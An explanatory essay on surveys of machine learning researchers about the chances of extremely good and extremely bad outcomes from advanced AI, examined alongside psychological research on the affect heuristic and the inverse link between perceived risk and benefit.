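# Why AI researchers expect both extreme benefits and extreme harms from advanced AI

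## The survey question and the puzzle it raises

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of the machine learning researchers who answered a survey in October 2023 gave more than zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes for humanity from advanced AI, with human extinction as an example of the bad ones. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The survey belongs to a series that AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

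This seems to conflict with an older finding from psychology. When people judge technologies and everyday activities, they tend to think the beneficial ones are safe and the dangerous ones are of little use, and psychologists attribute at least part of that pattern to people's feelings. Someone who judged AI this way would probably be hopeful or afraid, but not both. Whether the two findings really conflict depends on what AI Impacts asked and what the psychologists measured.

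### Five outcomes that add to 100%

The question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the surveys define as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The bar is very high because "every task" covers surgery and house wiring as well as programming. It is lower than it sounds in one respect, because respondents are told to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

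Respondents then assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and consider how good or bad its overall effect on humanity will be in the long run. They divide 100% among five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them come "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

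A respondent might answer 20, 35, 20, 15 and 10 percent, from best to worst. The format predates the AI Impacts surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that they gave experts the same five labels in 2012 and 2013, describing the worst as "existential catastrophe". The current examples date from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) reused them in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

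Because the question assumes that HLMI will be built, a researcher who gives 10% to "extremely bad" is giving the chance of disaster if HLMI comes. If the same researcher thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will build HLMI, the overall chance of disaster by this route is 5%, and the chance of an extremely good outcome halves too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that not every AI researcher takes the arrival of such machines for granted, and that almost any answer to questions built on the assumption could support alarming conclusions. His objection is a good reason not to treat the figures as plain forecasts. It applies less to using them as a measure of what researchers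 expect from the technology once it exists, because the assumption affects good and bad outcomes in the same way.

The five answers must add to 100%, so a respondent who wants to raise "extremely good" by ten points has to take ten points from the other answers, which include "extremely bad." Psychologists who study risk usually ask for separate ratings of how risky and how beneficial a thing is, so a participant can give it the highest rating on both.

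Cars can rate high on both benefit and risk because they are useful and also kill people. But rapid growth in human flourishing and human extinction cannot both be the long-run outcome, so a researcher who gives 20% to one and 10% to the other is unsure which future is coming. Expecting AI to be a mixed blessing is a different view, which belongs in the middle of the scale.

An average score does not show whether a researcher gives weight to both extremes. Zhang and colleagues list the five options with scores from 2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad". On that scale, a researcher who splits 100% probability evenly between flourishing and extinction averages zero, as does one who is certain that HLMI will make no difference.

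AI Impacts also asks each respondent one of three versions of a second question, about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The 5% chance of extinction that made headlines comes from this second type of question, although the median for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question is also 5%. The puzzle starts with the five-outcome question because it is the only one in which the same person gives probabilities for both good and bad outcomes.

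### One feeling, two judgments

Psychologists use the word "affect" for the sense that something is good or bad, which often arrives before any reasoning does. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, give the examples of "treasure" and "hate", words that readers react to almost at once. The affect heuristic is the mental short cut of judging a thing's risks and benefits from one overall feeling of liking or disliking it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, describe a pool of good and bad feelings attached to a person's images of the thing. People consult this pool because doing so takes less effort than weighing pros and cons.

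Mobile phones were one of the items in their experiments. A woman who loves her phone will say phones are very useful and not very dangerous, because her liking for it comes to mind when she answers each question. The facts behind the two questions have little to do with each other, since the pleasure of calling home is no evidence about how many drivers crash while texting. A neighbour who finds phones irritating gives the opposite answers, and her irritation is an equally poor basis for them.

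Many such judgments together produce an inverse link, in which things judged riskier tend to be judged less beneficial. People tend to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. Finucane and colleagues (2000) find this strange because they would expect actual risk and benefit to go together, if anything. A very beneficial activity may be safe or dangerous, but a dangerous activity with no benefits is unlikely to last, since people would ban it. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić and colleagues, 2021), a replication of the earlier work, repeats this argument. The argument rests on plausibility, and the 2000 experiments did not measure actual risks or benefits.

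The heuristic is one explanation of the observed link. Finucane and colleagues raise another, that a person could calmly work out whether something is good on balance and then base the answers to both questions on that one judgment. They tried to tell the two explanations apart through experiments with hurried judgments and one-sided information.

### What a correlation compares

The inverse link is a claim about correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Height and weight are positively correlated, because taller people tend to be heavier, while altitude and air temperature are negatively correlated. A value near zero means that the two quantities have little or no straight-line relationship, though they may be related in some other way.

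Research on risk can look for an inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit across technologies, across people, or within one person over time. Often, a group of people rates twenty or so technologies, and psychologists average the ratings for each one and check whether those with high average benefit have low average risk. In a comparison across people, everyone rates a single technology, such as mobile phones, and psychologists check whether those who see more benefit in it than others do also see less risk. Within one person, the link is between changes in the two judgments. For example, someone who reads that nuclear power has a good safety record might lower their rating of its risk and also raise their rating of its benefits, even though the text didn't mention benefits.

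Perceived risk and benefit can be strongly negatively correlated across technologies but only weakly correlated across people judging the same technology. If everyone agreed that vaccines are safe and useful and cigarettes are neither, that agreement alone would produce a strong negative correlation across technologies, even if the small differences between people's views of vaccines followed no pattern. Something like this happened in Finucane and colleagues' study among participants who were not under time pressure. The correlation was −0.75 across 23 technologies and activities, while the correlation across people, calculated separately for each item, averaged only −0.12.

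The five-outcome question asks many researchers about one technology, so any correlation in its answers is a correlation across people and should not be compared with the −0.75. Because one round of the survey asks each researcher the question only once, it also can't show how any single researcher's estimate changes with new information.

### The puzzle, and a doubt about it

If one feeling drives both judgments, a researcher who likes AI should expect much good from it and little harm, and one who dislikes it should expect the reverse. People who choose careers in AI presumably like it, on the whole. Yet many of them see a real chance of both great benefit and great harm. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. AI Impacts wrote in its summary that "high hopes and dire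 concerns are usually found together".

The same combination of views appears outside surveys. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", and also described a real risk that AI's capabilities would outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement shows that people who build the technology can hold both views and are willing to say so publicly, but it can't show how common this is because people chose whether to sign.

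Perhaps researchers know enough about AI to judge its benefits and harms separately, whereas a layperson would judge both by a single feeling. But the 64% describes the range of outcomes that individual researchers consider possible. It doesn't measure whether the researchers who are more hopeful than their colleagues are also more afraid, as a positive correlation would. Two invented groups of four researchers illustrate the difference. The table gives each person's probability for the two extremes, with the rest going to the three middle options.

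| Researcher | Group A: extremely good | Group A: extremely bad | Group B: extremely good | Group B: extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 1% |

All eight people give both extremes a probability above zero, so the figure corresponding to the survey's 64% would be 100% in either group. In group A, the most hopeful people are the least afraid, as the affect heuristic would predict, and the correlation between hope and fear is about −0.97. In group B, hope and fear rise together, with a correlation of almost exactly +1. The survey's 64% is compatible with either pattern, or with no relationship between the two. It also doesn't distinguish a researcher who gave 1% to each extreme from one who gave 45% to each, and it leaves out the 36% who gave zero to at least one.

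The affect heuristic is also more modest than the puzzle suggests. Liking something lowers how risky people judge it to be, but the heuristic's proponents didn't claim that it lowers the judged risk to zero. A researcher who would have given "extremely bad" a 20% chance in a neutral mood, but gives it 5% out of fondness for the field, fits the theory and still counts among the people who expect both.

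### Two uses of the same figures

The answers matter because people cite them for opposite purposes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites the probability that knowledgeable people put on catastrophe as a reason for serious attention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses the 2023 survey as its benchmark for expert opinion, and compares the researchers' median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment with a median in the 40–60% range among the audience at a Harvard event. By September 2026, such estimates were in the general news. Scribner's Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported growing public interest in "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, after a warning from the AI company Anthropic.

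Others attribute the estimates to bias or a lack of careful thought. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, puts experts' belief in AI catastrophe down to "a general foreboding about the future coupled with motivated reasoning". Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before they answer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes the claims that fiction has taught the public to fear AI and that talk of extinction expresses status anxiety. It also includes the opposite charge, made by six speakers, that researchers and institutions play the danger down because it unsettles them.

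AI Impacts argues in the *FAQ* on its methods that researchers' guesses disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that they should be treated as rough estimates that call for closer analysis. How much even a rough estimate should count depends partly on where it came from. If a 10% chance of extinction mostly expresses a dislike of AI, it is weak evidence about AI. But simple bias doesn't easily explain why the same researcher would hold both hopes and fears. General foreboding would explain the fear of extinction but not the expectation of rapid growth in human flourishing, and loyalty to the field would explain the expectation but not the fear.

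## What researchers answered from 2012 to the present

Between 2012 and 2023, AI experts answered the five-outcome question in five surveys. Each time, as a group, they expected more good than harm but assigned some probability to catastrophe. The table gives the results for the two extremes.

| Survey | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | "Extremely good" | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
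| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 170 | 31% | mean 24% | mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | median 20% | median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 20% | median 20% | median 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | median 10%, mean 24% | median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | median 10% | median 5%, mean 9% |

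The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, and the mean is the ordinary average. A few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. For example, if five researchers gave 0, 2, 5, 10 and 53 percent to "extremely bad", the median would be 5% and the mean 14%, the same as in 2022. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that a median of 5% doesn't mean that about 5% of researchers expect disaster.

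Medians also needn't add up to 100%. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2016 medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent, which total 80%. The median researcher for one outcome is usually not the median researcher for the next, so the pair "20% and 5%" doesn't describe any particular researcher.

### From chosen groups to whole conferences

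Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups of experts: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The machine they described only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than HLMI.

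The groups' answers differed. The Oxford participants gave an average of 28% to "extremely good" and 24% to "extremely bad", so more than half of their probability went to the two ends of the scale. The most cited authors gave 20% and 8%, the philosophy conference 17% and 18%, and the Greek association 31% and 6%, although only 26 of its 250 members replied. Of the 170 answers, 72 came from the Oxford meetings, so the overall mean of 18% for "extremely bad" depends heavily on people interested enough in AGI to attend a conference on it.

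AI Impacts dropped this kind of selection in 2016 and wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML conferences, whatever their views about the future. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. Their median probabilities, which Grace and colleagues reproduce, were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent, from the best outcome to the worst. These are close to the 2016 results, except that the median for the worst outcome fell from 5 to 2 percent.

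### Lower hopes by 2022

The next AI Impacts survey ran from June to August 2022. The median for "extremely good" had fallen from 20% in 2016 to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that researchers had become somewhat less optimistic. Zhang and colleagues still found 20% in 2019, so most of the fall probably came after that, while language models were improving quickly.

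A halved median can exaggerate how much opinion changed. If most people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 20% to 10% when a modest number of respondents lower their answers. The 2022 mean for "extremely good" was 24%, well above the median, so a minority of researchers must still have given that outcome a much higher probability.

The median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, but AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who put the chance at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median didn't change because this shift was among answers above it. In 2022, nearly half of the respondents gave "extremely bad" a chance of at least 10%. On average, respondents that year assigned 31% to the two bad outcomes together and 50% to the two good ones.

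### October 2023 in full

AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey from 5 to 24 October. It added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR to the earlier venues, NeurIPS and ICML. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,704 answered the five-outcome question.

The 64% who gave more than zero to both extremes come to about 1,700 people. Grace and colleagues also class respondents as net optimists if they gave the two good outcomes more total probability than the two bad ones, and as net pessimists if they did the reverse. Many in each group saw a serious chance of the extreme that went against their own leaning. Net optimists made up 68% of the sample, and 48% of them gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good".

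Across the whole sample, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, and 38% gave at least 10%. So no more than 58% of respondents can have given 5% or more to both extremes, and the 64% figure must include some people who gave less than 5% to at least one of them.

Net optimists were less likely than other respondents to give "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Of the net optimists, 48% did so, compared with nearly eight in ten of the rest. The second figure can be worked out from the published percentages. Net optimists were 68% of the sample, so those who gave at least 5% were about 33% of all respondents. The other 25 points of the overall 58% must have come from the remaining third of the sample. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because a net pessimist must put some probability on bad outcomes.

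Grace and colleagues also charted the answers of 800 randomly chosen respondents. Each respondent has a thin vertical bar divided into five bands, whose heights show the probabilities that person gave. The bars are ordered by overall optimism, calculated as a weighted sum of the five probabilities. Some bars are almost entirely "good" or almost entirely "bad", but Grace and colleagues point out that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones.

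AI Impacts charted the 2022 data twice, and the order of the bars affects what a reader notices. Sorting by the probability of the worst outcome groups the most frightened researchers in a block at one end, which led Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, to remark on its growth from 3% to 9%. Sorting by overall optimism scatters some of the same people through the middle, because their hopes offset their fears.

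The Generation Lab, a polling firm, surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023 about where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic, close to the 68% who were net optimists in the AI Impacts sample. But each professor had to choose one position, so optimists could not record that they also saw a risk of disaster.

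### Less weight on the extremes in 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, the median probabilities that respondents gave to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes did not change, but the means fell. Grace and colleagues describe the fall as slight, though the mean for "extremely bad" dropped by about a third, from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents giving that outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The change came mostly from fewer people giving high answers.

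The five-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the two samples had 559 and 2,704 answers to this question. The wider set of venues doesn't seem to explain it either, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

Survey dropout is a more promising explanation. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and about a quarter never answered the five-outcome question. If those who left early were less worried than those who stayed, the 2022 mean was too high. But dropout can explain only part of the difference, because even if all 179 missing respondents had given "extremely bad" a probability of zero, the 2022 mean would have been about 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean of 9%.

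So researchers probably did become, on average, a little less inclined to expect catastrophe, or the 2023 invitation reached a somewhat calmer group. Either would be surprising, because by then ChatGPT had appeared, two widely signed open letters had warned of the dangers of AI, and the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved up from 2060 to 2047.

### Who answered and who stayed away

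All of these results come from a minority of the people invited. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone from the six venues whose contact details it could find, and 15% took part. That rate is about normal for a list that long. A 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and expected about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 names.

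A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Researchers who are anxious about AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying people, usually $50, so that those without strong feelings also had a reason to reply. Some recipients will still have recognised the organisation or followed links to its earlier surveys.

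AI Impacts also looked at where less worried researchers might have dropped out of the survey. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction came up only on the third. Few people stopped once they had started. Grace worked out a worst case for the extinction estimates, in which the least worried 5% left before the end and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the question. The true medians would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and both would still be 5%.

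Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, the median probability given for extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%. This is good evidence that the 5% median does not come from campaigners.

These checks are weaker evidence on whether the figures exaggerate hope, because AI Impacts designed most of them to answer the charge that the figures exaggerate fear. A different kind of self-selection could exaggerate both. Researchers who think HLMI is a fantasy might ignore the survey, and if they had answered, they would probably have put most of their 100% in the middle of the scale. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such people could be as many as 10% of non-respondents, although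 she doubts it.

If such refusals made up 10% of the non-respondents, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited, given the 15% response rate. If all of these people would have given zero to both extremes, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the share giving weight to both extremes would fall from 64% to about 59%. This estimate supports Grace's view that the effect is small, but it depends on the assumption about the other non-respondents, which nobody can check without getting answers from them.

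AI Impacts looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to give less extreme answers in both directions, so their under-representation slightly inflates the share of extreme answers. The error is limited because only about one in ten of the people invited were women. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher, so respondents in a balanced sample might have been slightly more worried.

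### Since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", and AI Impacts has since announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the previous one. It gives no figures for the five outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the fall in extreme answers continued.

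The newest usable figures for the five-outcome question therefore date from October 2023, more than three years ago. Respondents gave them less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Many have probably revised their estimates since, but the 2023 answers don't show in which direction.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. The closest question in the 2023 survey was which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27% and faster progress by 39%.

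The rise from 35% to more than half may not mean that unease has spread, because the two questions differ. AI Impacts asked what would make people feel optimistic, and "stop" was not among the options. Neither result measures how likely any outcome is, and a majority for slowing down doesn't imply that hopes have fallen. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI has a strong reason to want careful development, because a catastrophe would destroy those benefits.

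## How one feeling can drive judgments of both risk and benefit

According to the affect heuristic, people judge both risk and benefit from the same feeling. The words "nuclear power" might bring to mind cooling towers or Chernobyl, and past experience has attached a good or bad feeling to each image. Together, these feelings form an overall impression. If a psychologist asks how risky nuclear power is, a careful answer would require accident rates and a comparison with coal, but the person answers from the impression instead. They use the same impression to judge the benefits, so a good impression leads to a lower risk rating and a higher benefit rating, even though the person has never weighed risk against benefit.

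Finucane and colleagues took the idea that feeling comes first from the psychologist Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that feelings are often people's earliest reaction to a thing and steer the thinking that follows. In his example, people see a handsome house or an ugly one, not just a house. They also drew on Damasio's 1994 proposal that a lifetime of learning marks mental images with bodily feelings, which then act as alarms or encouragement. People with certain kinds of brain damage lack these markers and make worse decisions, so relying on feelings is often useful. It causes trouble with risk and benefit because a single impression can't carry separate information about each.

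If feeling is the only thing that links ratings of risk and benefit, the correlation between the two ratings is the product of each rating's correlation with feeling. For example, if feeling correlates at −0.6 with judged risk and +0.6 with judged benefit, the two ratings correlate at −0.36. Feeling then explains 36% of the variation in each rating (0.6 squared), and other things explain the rest. The two figures match in size because feeling affects both ratings equally in this example.

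### Liking and judging

Fischhoff and colleagues reported the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit in 1978, long before anyone tied it to feeling, and it puzzled researchers for years. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) had American participants judge the risks and benefits of activities and technologies such as pesticides and water fluoridation. They measured the link in two ways and found it robust. Its strength depended on each person's overall evaluation of the item. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it tended to do the reverse.

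That result fits the theory but doesn't show that the feeling comes first. Someone may dislike pesticides because they have already concluded, from what they have read, that pesticides are dangerous and not much use. To test the order, the psychologists had to change something and see how that affected the ratings.

### Rating against the clock

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that if people consult their feelings because doing so is quick, hurrying them should make them do it more. They recruited 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia, who rated 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to chemical plants, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. For 28 of the students, a clock ran down from green to red in 5.2 seconds, then a prompt to click appeared and the computer beeped until they did. The other 26 took as long as they liked.

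Time pressure made little difference to the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across the 23 items, which was −0.80 for the hurried students and −0.75 for the others. Without cigarettes and solar power, which had the most extreme ratings, the correlations weakened to −0.69 and −0.62.

Time pressure had a larger effect on the correlation across people, which averaged −0.12 without it and −0.37 with it. For alcohol, the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71, and for nuclear power from −0.07 to −0.30. For mobile phones, it weakened slightly, from −0.44 to −0.36.

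This supports the theory, though less firmly than the averages suggest. The hurried students took an average of 101 seconds to rate the risks and the others took 127, or about 4.4 and 5.5 seconds an item. One second is a small difference to base a theory of careful and careless thinking on. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the correlation for any single item is also unreliable, and only five of the 23 items showed a statistically significant difference between the groups.

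For many items, the Australians who were not under time pressure also showed a weaker link between perceived risk and benefit than Alhakami and Slovic's American participants had. Finucane and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have rushed even without a time limit, because the ratings were part of a longer experiment. They also raise the possibility of cultural differences.

### Telling people half the story

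The second experiment tested whether changing one judgment would also change the other. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated all three again. Some students read only that the risks were high. Others read only that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low.

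The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, and mentioned that the Three Mile Island accident had not harmed anyone's health. It gave no new reason to think nuclear power was useful. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, nearly as large a change.

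Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, Finucane and colleagues found a correlation of −0.75 between the shift in the judgment that the text addressed and the shift in the other judgment. Individual students were much less predictable. In 657 attempts, the text moved the judgment it addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other judgment moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, about twice as often as it moved the opposite way (23%), and stayed where it was in 31%. Both judgments therefore moved as predicted in fewer than one attempt in four.

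In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment using the original texts with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. They analysed the two countries separately and found correlations of −0.87 and −0.84 across the 12 combinations, at least as strong as the original. These are correlations between averages, each covering well over a hundred people, so the differences between individuals have mostly cancelled out. The size of the shifts is more informative, so the table gives the average change, on the 10-point scale, in the judgment that each text did not address.

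| What the text told people | The other judgment | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The first three rows fit the theory, but the last one doesn't. People who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits considerably lower, but they did not judge it riskier. There was a hint of this in the original data, where the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives were the only two of the twelve that failed to shift the other judgment in the predicted direction.

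Information about risk changes people's view of the benefits whether the risk is high or low, but information about benefits changes their view of the risk only when the benefits are high. Efendić and colleagues offer two explanations. News that something is not very useful may be too dull to change how people feel about it, whereas news of danger provokes an immediate reaction. Or people may sense that useless things are rarely dangerous, because society tends to get rid of the ones that are.

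In the replication, the American participants also rated how pleasant they felt at the time, and the inverse link was slightly stronger among those who felt better. Earlier researchers had put people into a bad mood and found that this strengthened the link. Few people in the replication felt bad, so it can't settle how passing moods affect the ratings.

### Other routes to the same ratings

Neither team measured how the participants felt about the technologies themselves, and Efendić and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown feeling to be the cause. They did find that the texts affected the second judgment largely through the first. People who changed their minds more about risk also changed their minds more about benefit. The affect heuristic predicts this, but it would also happen if people inferred one judgment from the other. The inverse link therefore needs testing against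 explanations that don't involve feeling.

People may rate risk and benefit inversely because they want to look consistent. Someone who has just called nuclear power dangerous may feel awkward praising it a minute later. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 602 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35 and a list of 64 activities. One group rated only the risks, another rated only the benefits, and a third rated both. The first two groups had no earlier answer to be consistent with, yet the correlation between their average ratings across activities was −0.86, compared with −0.85 in the group that rated both. An inverse link across activities therefore doesn't depend on people trying to look consistent. Consistency could still strengthen the link across people, but this design can't test that because nobody in the separate groups gave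 both ratings.

The activities on the list raise another doubt. When 41 students rated them in a follow-up, they gave cocaine 6.22 out of 7 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, and gave reading 1.42 for risk and 6.10 for benefit. The students could have reached those answers without the affect heuristic, because cocaine is dangerous and reading is good for people. Cocaine, ecstasy and shoplifting are also illegal, and according to Finucane and colleagues, people tend to ban things that are useless and dangerous. Risk and benefit may well be inversely related in fact on a list that includes such activities, so part of the −0.86 correlation may reflect accurate judgment.

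People might also reason that anything still in use must be worth its risks. A surgeon wouldn't perform a dangerous operation that did nothing for the patient, so someone who hears that an operation is dangerous can reasonably suppose that it does a lot of good. This reasoning links higher risk to higher benefit, so it can't explain why people who read about a technology's dangers lowered their rating of its benefits by a whole point. It could help explain responses to the low-benefit texts, since readers might think a fairly useless technology would not have survived if it were also dangerous.

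The most serious alternative explanation is that people answer questions about risk or benefit with a net figure, subtracting one from the other. Suppose a woman rates the benefits of natural gas 8 and the risks 3. If she takes "how beneficial is it?" to mean "how beneficial is it, all things considered?", she might answer 5. If she then reads that the risks are only a 1, her answer becomes 7, even though her opinion of what gas is good for hasn't changed. Finucane and colleagues assumed that people who thought analytically would change only their judgment of the quality they had read about. That is true of people who keep the two questions separate, but people who subtract would produce much the same results as people who consult their feelings.

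Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found evidence that risk ratings are net of benefits in data from the late 1970s, in which 175 people had rated dozens of hazards. They used the average ratings for 84 products, technologies and activities to test which features predicted a high risk rating when the others were held constant. Items that gave people more pleasure had lower risk ratings, with a standardised coefficient of −0.19, so an item one standard deviation higher on pleasure would be about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on risk. The coefficient for economic benefits was −0.14. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that a risk rating expresses whether people think something leaves them better or worse off, not the hazard alone.

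Their other results fit the affect heuristic just as well, however. Participants also rated how much dread each hazard inspired, which the questionnaire described as a gut reaction. Pleasure and economic benefits predicted dread (with coefficients of −0.38 and −0.28) about twice as strongly as they predicted perceived risk. The number of deaths people expected from a hazard barely affected dread but clearly affected perceived risk. If people merely subtracted benefits when rating risk, it would be odd for benefits to have their largest effect on the gut reaction.

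The results under time pressure are the best evidence against deliberate subtraction, which should be harder, and so rarer, when people have to hurry. The low-benefit texts also count against it, because if people were subtracting benefits from risks, reading that a technology had few benefits should have raised their risk ratings, and it did not. But people can decide at leisure whether a technology is good on balance, then quickly recall that view when asked. It would be hard to tell such a view from a feeling with the experiments described so far, and the difference may not matter much, because in both cases one overall judgment shapes two answers that should be separate.

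### Quick and slow thinkers

If the inverse link comes from relying on a first impression, it should be weaker in people who tend to check their first impressions. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with the 41 students in the follow-up, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students with higher scores did show a weaker inverse link, with a correlation of 0.44, or 0.32 after allowing for general intelligence. The second figure is only just statistically significant, and the study was small and tested several other abilities at the same time.

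A far larger study found the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including vaccines, pesticides and gene technology for plant breeding, and measured how much they enjoyed thinking hard. The people who enjoyed it were the ones who showed the inverse link, although the researchers had expected them to be less prone to it. For pesticides, the correlation between benefit and harm to humans was −0.39 among the 635 people who most enjoyed thinking, and +0.42 among the 500 who least enjoyed it.

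The positive correlation may come from how people filled in the form. Among those who least enjoyed thinking, every average for benefit or harm to humans lay between 6.7 and 7.4 on an 11-point scale, whether the question was about vaccines or pesticides. If some people tick mostly nines and others mostly fives, almost regardless of the question, their answers will correlate positively whatever they believe. The strong inverse link among people who enjoy thinking is harder to reconcile with the theory. Perhaps people who think a lot about a subject take a side and then bring their other opinions into line with it. An inverse link could then reflect a settled position as much as a hasty one.

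### How much of a risk judgment is feeling

Even where the inverse link is clear, it is often weak. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey about unlawful file sharing, found correlations between perceived risk and benefit of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. Perceived benefit accounted for only 2% of the variation in perceived risk for music and 4% for e-books. If feeling is the only link between the two ratings, it could account for about 15 to 20% of the variation in each, by the arithmetic at the start of this section. That larger figure is a fairer test of the theory, but it still leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

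Other factors clearly matter too. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, the strongest predictor of a hazard's rated risk was the threat people thought it posed to future generations, followed by expected deaths. The coefficient for the threat to future generations was 0.77, four times the size of the coefficient for pleasure.

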